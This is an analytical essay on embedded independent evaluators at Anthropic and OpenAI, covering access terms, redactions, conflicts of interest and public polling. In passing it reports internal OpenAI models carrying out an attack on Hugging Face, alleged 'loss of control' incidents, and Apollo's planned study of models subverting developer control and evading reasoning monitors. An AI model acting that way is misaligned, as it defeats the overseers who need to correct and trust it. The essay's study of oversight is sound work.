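Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum published its letter. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions for a credible embedded evaluation:

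1. Evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. The company does not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no reward depends on their findings.
2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms. The company can redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and only within a limited time. Evaluators can also speak directly to the company's board.
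4. The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding is secure enough to survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid private conversations with staff. The company may withhold its customers' sensitive data.

The signatories disagree about many other things. Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, signed alongside Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts many such warnings, and Joy Buolamwini, known for exposing bias in facial recognition. Their agreement suggests that supporting the conditions does not require any particular view of the danger.

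The letter lets the company choose its evaluator, as the Illinois and California laws do. The signatories also do not ask companies to act on an evaluator's findings, so a developer could meet all five conditions and still release a model against the evaluator's advice. They accept that their list is incomplete and want embedded evaluation to complement other kinds of oversight.

Several signatories work for organisations that expected to do the evaluating. They included Jacob Steinhardt, chief executive of Transluce, and a member of METR's policy staff, who both signed in a personal capacity. The letter was therefore partly an opening offer, and Transluce and METR later accepted less than it asked for.

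### Anthropic's paid and unpaid evaluators

In September Anthropic announced that it would embed staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now but wants pooled or government funding in the long run. It was also talking to METR and other nonprofits, which planned to use their own money to pilot "elements" of embedded evaluation, according to CNBC.

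Paying directly is a defensible way to start quickly, because a pooled fund needs other contributors and someone to run it. But Anthropic has set no deadline for changing this arrangement. Accenture also has more reason than a nonprofit to stay on good terms with a major AI developer, because of its main business. The nonprofits avoid that problem only because donors fund them.

Anthropic had meanwhile given METR access for a different project, which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the work began well before Amodei's pledge and was separate from it. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked from 12 August to 29 October. They held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data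 on model performance, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

METR called its access to internal data "unprecedented". Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still had less access than an employee might have, because it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

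METR's main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR relied heavily on an internal index of combined benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

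METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace had exactly doubled, Anthropic would have worked at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that METR disclosed disagreements among its staff about some of the evidence. The Evaluator Forum asked for this kind of openness about disagreement, though here the disagreement was within a single organisation.

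The best argument for deep access comes from METR's comparison of the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR also read the private version, which the public could not. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

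Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its private estimate but more reassuring. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Testing through an API would not have revealed the difference between the statement and the estimate.

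### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose when Anthropic did so and whether the missing material mattered. METR wrote in the report that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow further acceleration.

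McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the information was commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. Safety advocates should take the second reason seriously, since many of them want AI progress to slow down. Both reasons could fit the exceptions for intellectual property and public safety in the Evaluator Forum's letter. But Anthropic's contractual right to redact was much broader than these exceptions, and Anthropic alone decided how to use it. Readers cannot see the redacted evidence, so they have to trust both METR's assessment of it and Anthropic's decision to withhold it.

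METR had needed to withhold much less earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. A developer has more to hide when an evaluator studies how it makes progress than when the evaluator studies whether its agents misbehave, so the change does not necessarily mean that Anthropic had become more secretive. For the same reason, deeper access may well produce reports that outsiders find harder to check.

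METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. This restriction may matter more than a redaction, which readers can at least see. The figure would have helped show whether Anthropic, which had called for slower progress, was acting accordingly. The public knows about the dropped check only because METR disclosed it. If a company rejects a question at the start, the public may never learn of it.

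Anthropic does not seem to have punished METR for criticism. In a review published in May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion and relied too much on a weak staff survey. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. This evidence is encouraging but limited, and METR noted in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

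Anthropic also decides what follows from METR's findings, including whether it has crossed one of its own thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a post quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). She wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its safety policy and what new precautions it was taking.

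### OpenAI's October dismissals

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, saying they had violated its policies "on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed it had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was still committed to embedding external assessors. According to NPR, Korbak had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

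Outsiders have not seen the evidence needed to choose between these accounts. Both could be partly true, because an employee who told an evaluator more than OpenAI had authorised would have broken its policy by talking to the evaluator. The dispute would then be about whether the policy was reasonable. OpenAI has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, even if they do so for good reasons. But evaluators often learn what to look for from employees who mention something the company had not planned to disclose.

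Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If he is right, the dismissals could make evaluations less informative, whatever OpenAI intended. The Evaluator Forum's letter asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators and to permit candid conversations, but it includes no protection for employees who talk to evaluators.

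In his last week at OpenAI, Balesni also saw evaluators negotiating for small improvements in their access. He said he asked colleagues why these talks were necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and that nobody had a good answer.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced that the negotiations had led to agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models or safeguards. OpenAI said that, depending on the evaluation, assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. It tied the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

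OpenAI was also under legal pressure, as California sued the company in the week of the announcement. ITPro reported the Attorney General's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A company facing such a lawsuit has good reason both to show that it welcomes scrutiny and to control what its employees tell outsiders.

Transluce has described its terms in the most detail. From early December, its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in its models. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model generates while working towards an answer. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it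 asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and office space. OpenAI must approve each member of the team.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce has editorial control, with two exceptions. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. The second restriction is serious because internal models carried out the Hugging Face attack. Transluce could find the same tendencies in a new internal model and be unable to tell the public, though it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can bring complaints to it directly.

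Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, the longest of the engagements with a stated length. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such subversion, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. If all six work full time, Apollo will put in about two person-years of work, nearly four times what METR put into its assessment of Anthropic. Apollo already knows OpenAI's methods well from earlier joint research, which should help it find problems but also makes it less of an outsider.

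OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It will publish two reports. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

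Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee says that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo could report this if the system's records showed it. If Apollo found no records and OpenAI refused to confirm the claim, Apollo could report only the refusal and how that refusal limited its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and a careful evaluator would want to check such a claim anyway, but the rule protects a company most when the company keeps poor records.

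METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run METR can set its own priorities, test saved versions of the model and read monitoring records. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and had also asked to examine internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed work was less than METR had proposed. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on what it will cover. It is unclear how long METR's work will last and what OpenAI may redact from it.

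Goodfire's arrangement is the hardest to call an independent evaluation. Its researchers study what happens inside a model as it processes information, and they will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Goodfire says it will have "deep access" to models and systems but doesn't define the phrase. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work, though he was glad OpenAI was getting the help. The work could make OpenAI's models safer even if the public learned very little from it.

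### Employee-level access

Critics accused OpenAI of breaking Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

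Mowshowitz also objected that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Giving them all Slack accounts would not resolve this objection. Amodei had described such checks as the main purpose of embedded evaluators. An assessor could show that a model behaves well without discovering, for example, that managers had skipped a safety review to release it sooner.

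OpenAI replied that there were no standards for embedded evaluations. It said assessors could ask to speak to more employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said OpenAI was giving them access to the tools and models most important for checking its safety claims.

OpenAI is right that nobody has settled the standards, and Anthropic had said the same about its own programme in September. Some of OpenAI's restrictions are reasonable. Charnock and colleagues expect on-site evaluators to come across secrets, and they suggest vetting staff and supervising their work. But the lack of an industry standard does not explain why OpenAI fell short of a standard its own chief executive had set. The list of approved contacts is particularly hard to defend after the dismissals, since an employee with a serious concern may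 not want to raise it through the company.

Although OpenAI had subpoenaed his group a year earlier, Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the agreements were reasonable as a first step towards better ones. He did call METR's scope extremely narrow. Transluce and OpenAI already plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and deeper access. Calvin's patience will look justified if Transluce can then speak to staff without prior approval and publish findings about internal models, but Korbak's reading will be more convincing if Transluce gets more time under the same restrictions.

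### Where developers conceded and where they held back

The table compares each engagement with the Evaluator Forum's five conditions. "Unclear" means neither side has publicly described the engagement in enough detail to judge whether it meets that condition.

| Engagement | Independence | Several evaluators | Publication | Protection from retaliation | Employee-level access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
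| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | METR unpaid | Two nonprofits on one team | Findings published; OpenAI's right to cut unclear | Unclear | No; six days and no use of the model |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Paid by Anthropic; sells AI services | Anthropic in talks with nonprofits | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | Unpaid; free tokens | One organisation, which reported internal disagreement | Main conclusions published; most key evidence redacted | Unclear | Partial; extensive data, limited systems |
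| METR at OpenAI, from November | METR takes no payment for such work | One of four | Unclear | Unclear | No; one training run |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Payment unclear; earlier joint research | One of four | Two reports, with redactions | Unclear | No; approved contacts only |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Unpaid; OpenAI approves its staff | One of four | Released models only, with redactions | Unclear, but it can complain to a board committee | No |
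| Goodfire at OpenAI | Payment unclear; mainly serves OpenAI's researchers | One of four | Some findings | Unclear | Unclear |

Developers have conceded more on publication than they would need to if they only wanted to reassure people. In the same month as its planned stock market listing, Anthropic let METR contradict the impression given by Anthropic's own risk report. OpenAI agreed not to redact Apollo's findings merely for being unfavourable, a clear improvement on its right to approve METR's June post. Both companies also let evaluators tell the public what the evaluators could not see, which makes it more embarrassing for the companies to impose restrictions.

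The developers have kept more control over what evaluators examine, whom they talk to and what evidence they can show than over what they conclude. This control is more useful to a developer than a veto over conclusions, because an evaluator cannot reach an unfavorable conclusion about something it never examined. Money seems to have been a smaller obstacle than access. The nonprofits did most of their work unpaid, but METR and Transluce still had to accept narrower access than they wanted.

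The blanks on retaliation are harder to interpret. A company that did not intend to punish an evaluator would lose little by promising not to, but the contracts may contain unpublished promises. Evaluators say the punishment they fear is not being invited back, and even a binding promise not to retaliate would not oblige a company to invite them again.

Nearly all of METR's work has depended on such invitations. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments up to September 2026, and 19 of them were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone could download. The embedded cases come from only two companies, and both volunteered, so they are weak evidence of how a developer with more to hide would treat an evaluator.

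OpenAI's new programme has not yet produced the most important evidence. Transluce should finish its six weeks in mid-January 2027, and Apollo's four months will run until at least March. No evaluator in these cases has publicly told a developer to stop a release, so nobody yet knows whether either company would comply.

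## Interviews and surveys on motives and trust

The contracts that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2026 show what each company would accept, but not why it wanted evaluators. Researchers can ask the people involved, but companies and campaign groups both have reasons to describe their motives as public-spirited. An answer is easier to believe when it makes the speaker's side look bad, and when the speaker is anonymous and gains nothing by giving it.

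### What practitioners say about testing

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts*, compared what people in the field said with what developers published. They examined 186 reports that developers issued when releasing a model, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. On each subject, a report scored 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result.

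Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations 2.64. Part of this gap comes from how the study chose its sources. The study included outsiders' evaluations because they covered at least one of the seven subjects, whereas a developer's report scored 0 for every subject it left out. The scores measure detail, so a badly designed test could still get a 3 if it was described well.

The researchers then interviewed ten people in September and October 2025, for 45 to 90 minutes each. The paper describes them as representatives of model developers, but two were academics and one was from a civil society organisation. Of the rest, five were from companies and two from nonprofits. The researchers found them through their own professional contacts. The interviewees are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether any worked for a frontier developer.

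One company employee said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another mentioned legal compliance and reducing risk. An academic thought companies focused more on offensive output than on bias because offensive output was more likely to damage their reputations. Some interviewees gave practical reasons for not testing, such as a shortage of staff or a lack of good tests.

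They were also frank about what companies leave out. One said companies had stopped reporting environmental costs because the subject had become "touchy" and they did not want to look bad. The employee who had mentioned product adoption said bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate.

Developers' reports are consistent with much of this. Developers covered sensitive content most consistently. The average score for reporting on environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Developers had reported these costs before, so difficulty alone does not explain the fall well. The evidence on bias is weaker. The average score for bias reporting was only 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 but rose to 1.09 in the next, when the sample contained just eleven models.

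The interviews are not fully independent of the reports, because the interviewers showed people charts of the reporting trends before asking for explanations. Still, nobody had to give an explanation that embarrassed their own industry. I am more cautious about the remarks on what "companies" do, since an interviewee may know little about decisions at other firms.

Commercial motives do not explain every gap in reporting either. In reports published at release, nonprofit developers averaged 0.56, the same as companies, although the nonprofits reported more on environmental costs. A nonprofit with nothing to sell has less reason to hide a bad result, so gaps in its reporting are more likely to come from a lack of staff or methods. Some companies may leave out information for the same reason.

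Reuel and colleagues left out tests by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, which mostly concern other risks, so the study's scores do not measure how open developers are about catastrophic dangers. Anthropic has asked for stricter outside testing than most developers have, but its reports in the study's sample averaged 0.51, below OpenAI's 0.74 and Google's 1.30, and contained nothing on environmental impact. Consumer and labour groups have reason to doubt that a developer that supports outside testing will also support it for the harms these groups care about.

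### The Frontier Model Forum's reasons

Developers give more respectable reasons for outside assessment when they speak together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, describes three uses for outside assessors in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). They can confirm a developer's work, for example by repeating a test that a model only narrowly passed. They can apply their own methods, including attacks on the model's safeguards. They can supply expertise that the developer lacks, such as a biologist's knowledge of which steps in making a weapon are hardest.

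The technical case is convincing, partly because the Forum admits that developers make mistakes. It notes that repeating a test can expose errors in the original, and that safety arguments sometimes treat a failure to find danger as proof that there is none. The Forum could easily have left these points out of a document meant only to reassure the public.

The qualifications matter more for independence. Members use outside assessors "where appropriate", and each developer decides when to bring them in and how thorough their assessments are. These assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal processes, and assessors should receive only the minimum information they need. The Forum even allows sufficiently independent employees to do some of the open-ended work. It leaves funding to be addressed later.

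Letting the developer decide how much outside checking a model needs is also circular. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a limited check may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, but the developer's own tests usually determine how far away the model is. If those tests miss most of the information a model can provide about making pathogens, the model will look safe, and the developer will see little need for the outsiders who might have found the mistake.

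The industry held this position a year before Altman promised outsiders the same access as employees. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements, with their approved contacts and limited scope, are closer to the Forum's position than to Altman's promise.

### Polls on independent testing

Pollsters have surveyed the public far more often than they have surveyed experts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on a survey that opened on 30 April and closed just before the attack on Hugging Face, so it cannot show whether the attack changed anyone's mind. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter is better evidence of what experts want from an evaluation, because its signatories endorsed specific conditions. But the letter includes only people who agreed with it, so it does not show how common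 their views are among experts.

In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 89% of American adults supported requiring companies to have independent evaluators review their most powerful systems before deployment. Verasight, a polling company, paid for the survey itself, according to its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). It has no obvious stake in how the law treats evaluators.

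Fathom does have a stake, since it sponsored California's SB 813. Yet Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 86% considered verification important "even if it slows innovation", while Verasight's question mentioned no drawback. Mentioning a drawback made Fathom's question harder to agree with, but asking only about importance made it easier, because a person can think verification is important without wanting a law that requires it.

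Verasight's figure probably overstates how settled people's opinions are, because respondents could support or oppose the requirement but could not say they were unsure. When asked in the same survey whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they did not know enough about the situation.

High support for independent testing also does not prove that people care about independence, because they may simply want somebody to test AI. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 79% would require AI programs that make important decisions about people, in areas such as hiring and health care, to pass a government test. Respondents first read arguments on both sides, and majorities found even the opposing arguments convincing.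 In the Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1 Americans Want the White House to Safety-Test AI*, 79% of Kamala Harris voters supported safety evaluation under Trump's White House.

Gallup provides better evidence on independence because it asked about several possible testers. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for each company. Respondents could evidently choose more than one, so many may want experts and officials to work together.

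Few polls offer a choice between voluntary testing and a legal requirement. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation offered one in a poll covered by The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). Among Republican voters, 71% preferred mandatory testing, 17% voluntary testing and 12% no testing before release. Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* reports that 67% of respondents had a positive impression of its voluntary scheme and 17% a negative one, but this does not show that they would prefer the scheme to a compulsory audit.

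| Poll | Who ran or paid for it | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Polling company, at its own expense | 1,690 adults, June 2026 | Support for required independent review before deployment | 89% support |
| Fathom | Sponsor of SB 813 | National survey, spring 2026 | Importance of verification "even if it slows innovation" | 86% important |
| Vigers and Lall | Gallup, with the Special Competitive Studies Project | National survey of adults, 2025 | Who should test AI before release | Experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
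| Program for Public Consultation | University of Maryland | 1,202 adults, July–August 2025 | Required government test for decision-making AI | 79% in favour |
| The Hill | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Republican voters, May 2026 | Mandatory, voluntary or no testing | 71%, 17%, 12% |

### Whom people trust

The wording of a question changes how trustworthy developers appear. In Fathom's 2026 poll, 71% of respondents trusted independent experts to govern AI, while 61% trusted technology companies, 51% federal agencies and 37% elected officials. But when Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in a dispute over safety, only 15% chose the companies, while 49% chose the government and 35% were unsure. People can trust a company to help govern AI without wanting it to overrule the government.

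Fathom treats the public's trust in experts as a mandate for giving outside experts a formal role, which is a stronger conclusion than its polling supports. Trust in experts had risen by 15 percentage points since its 2025 poll (summarised in a Fathom press release), but trust in technology companies had also risen, by 11 points. People who trust independent experts might also trust them less if they knew that, under SB 813, the company being verified chooses and pays them.

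Many Americans doubt AI developers' motives. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought companies proposed AI regulations mainly to benefit themselves, 9% thought they did so mainly to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% were unsure. These answers suggest that a developer cannot gain much credibility just by endorsing rules and needs an evaluator whom suspicious people will believe. They are not evidence of the companies' actual motives, which employees know more about than the public does.

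### Questions the polls leave out

Verasight found that 89% of respondents wanted companies to disclose safety test results, and 81% would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk. In the Program for Public Consultation's survey, 78% supported government audits that required companies to fix any problems. Most of the public therefore seems willing to let someone block releases or require fixes, the power that developers have been slowest to concede to evaluators. None of these questions specified how long a release might be delayed or who would decide whether a risk was serious enough.

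The polls in the table had no question about who should pay or choose the evaluator, the details that mattered most in Gujarat. A pollster could study the effect of payment by telling half the respondents that the developer pays the evaluator and the other half that a common fund does. Verasight ran a similar experiment on a proposal to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. Support was 64% among the half of respondents who were told that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and 69% among those who read only that "a Senator" had.

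Federal pre-emption has the same problem. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in early 2026 that 52% wanted the federal government to lead on regulating AI and 15% wanted the states to. A developer could cite this in favour of pre-emption, but people who want Congress to lead may not want it to cancel state laws before passing its own, and 68% said in the summer that government had done too little to regulate AI.

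### Stated motives and the theory

The interviews support the theory that developers want credibility. Employees said that tests happen when they help sell a product, and companies paid most attention to the failures most likely to embarrass them. The fall in environmental reporting fits the prediction that developers resist scrutiny when they expect a bad finding. This is a risk for advocates who rely on voluntary evaluation, because companies can stop taking part when a subject becomes awkward.

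Some evidence supports the theory that a law can help organisations do what none of them will do alone. One nonprofit interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that better reporting needed agreement across the field and that legislation was what was missing. However, that person did not work for a company competing for customers, and the theory most needs testing at such companies.

In the published interviews, no one admits that a company used evaluation to burden its rivals or prevent a law. This is weak evidence against those motives, because people who run tests seldom decide what a company's lobbyists do. Executives and lobbyists would know more but would also have more reason to give a flattering answer.

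Researchers have studied advocates' private motives even less. Only one of the ten interviewees came from civil society, and the interviewers asked about obstacles to testing, not about whether advocates benefit from the money and jobs that evaluation brings to their field. Leicht's suspicion that advocates do benefit therefore rests on funding records and individual cases, much like the suspicions about developers.

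## Rules and funding designs meant to protect independence

Studies of other industries suggest that an examiner may be lenient when the company it examines chooses it, pays it, decides whether it gets more work, or controls what it publishes. Most written rules on conflicts of interest deal with payment. A funding design can also take the choice of examiner and decisions about future work away from the company, but it then gives those powers to whoever runs the fund.

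### AEF-1 and METR's policy

The AI Evaluator Forum published a standard called AEF-1, or "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations", on 4 December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. METR staff contributed to the standard. So the evaluators wrote their own rules, as Brundage complained developers were doing.

Under clause 2.2, the developer must not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". An evaluator that belonged to the developer would fail this test, but one paid a flat fee for one report would probably pass, unless it depended on such fees to survive.

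Clause 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest that are relevant to the evaluation. Item 3 covers shares, including any stake that the developer's competitor holds in the evaluator. Item 5 covers staff who work on the evaluation while also working for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator that discloses these conflicts can still do the work, and the coin-jar experiments suggest that readers won't correct for a disclosed conflict very well. Neither requirement limits a developer's power to pick its evaluator or to stop inviting one it dislikes.

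METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in the relevant report. METR refuses money from developers, which goes further than AEF-1's disclosure requirement. For staff, the policy relies more on METR's judgement about which ties matter and what to do about them.

### Bak-Coleman's loopholes

After Bak-Coleman published his map of evaluators' ties, people involved in the Forum referred him to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he complains that the standard runs to about 19 pages, while medical journals use a policy about a page long, and that it cites almost nothing from the large literature on conflicts of interest outside AI.

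Bak-Coleman's most convincing criticism concerns the word "simultaneously" in the question about employment. An evaluator can truthfully answer "no" even if one of its employees left the developer last month, just finished consulting for it, or has a job offer from it. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

One person on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR accurately answered "No" to AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment. But Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR evidently disclosed more than the question required. The example therefore counts against AEF-1 more than against METR's honesty. Disclosure also has limits, since a person who has disclosed job talks may want the job just as much. A stricter rule would remove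 anyone in such talks from the assessment.

Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the system card for its model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI among others. Bak-Coleman says the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention Cunningham's earlier job at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman found these ties on the two men's own websites and in published credits, so nobody had hidden them, but a reader of either report would have had to look for them.

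Past employment can also create a continuing financial tie. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that people who leave AI companies often can't sell their shares for some time. Asking about the previous four years would add only a few lines to a checklist, but banning everyone with such a tie would deprive the field of many of the people who understand these systems best.

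Bak-Coleman also objects that clause 2.2 bars control only by the developer under examination, so OpenAI could control an evaluator that examined Anthropic, and vice versa. His example is Goodfire, which OpenAI admitted as an assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let Goodfire continue as an assessor. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter about the people who write their guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

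Bak-Coleman concedes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Anthropic's investment would also give Goodfire a reason to be harsh on OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, or to pass on what it learned. OpenAI chose Goodfire anyway, and it could easily have known about the investment, which was public. The example is good evidence of a gap in the rule, but it does little to show that Goodfire is biased.

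AEF-1 covers shares that a spouse or dependant holds directly. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares to his sister, a case that no specific question in the checklist covers. The Hugging Face investigator's marriage to Paul Christiano is harder to classify, because his later seat on the board of OpenAI's foundation isn't a shareholding. The general duty to disclose conflicts should cover both cases, but under that duty the evaluator decides what counts as a conflict.

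He also objects that AEF-1 cannot address future access and that it lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The Forum could fix the second problem fairly easily by asking large donors to declare such holdings. But regulating evaluators can't secure future access, because developers can withhold it. A contract that guaranteed an evaluator several future assessments, whatever it found in the current one, would help more than any checklist.

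Bak-Coleman's claim that the evaluations are "clearly captured" goes beyond his evidence, because his examples establish ties but none shows that a tie changed a finding. The gaps in AEF-1 are still worth closing, since most of the fixes would put very little burden on honest evaluators.

### Direct payment and philanthropy

When a developer pays an evaluator directly, the evaluator's independence depends mostly on safeguards on publication, because the developer keeps the other three powers. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to people familiar with the talks. In September Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Anthropic's position appeared to have softened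 by 8 October, at least towards some evaluators.

Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. If Accenture counts as new, Anthropic can veto its reports, while METR, which is unpaid, has more freedom. That would give the paid evaluator less protection, although it needs more. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve whole reports and only redacted confidential information.

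The companies reasonably worried that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Both measures would protect secrets but weaken independence somewhat. Staff might speak less freely in front of a colleague, and the ban would make each evaluator more dependent on a single developer.

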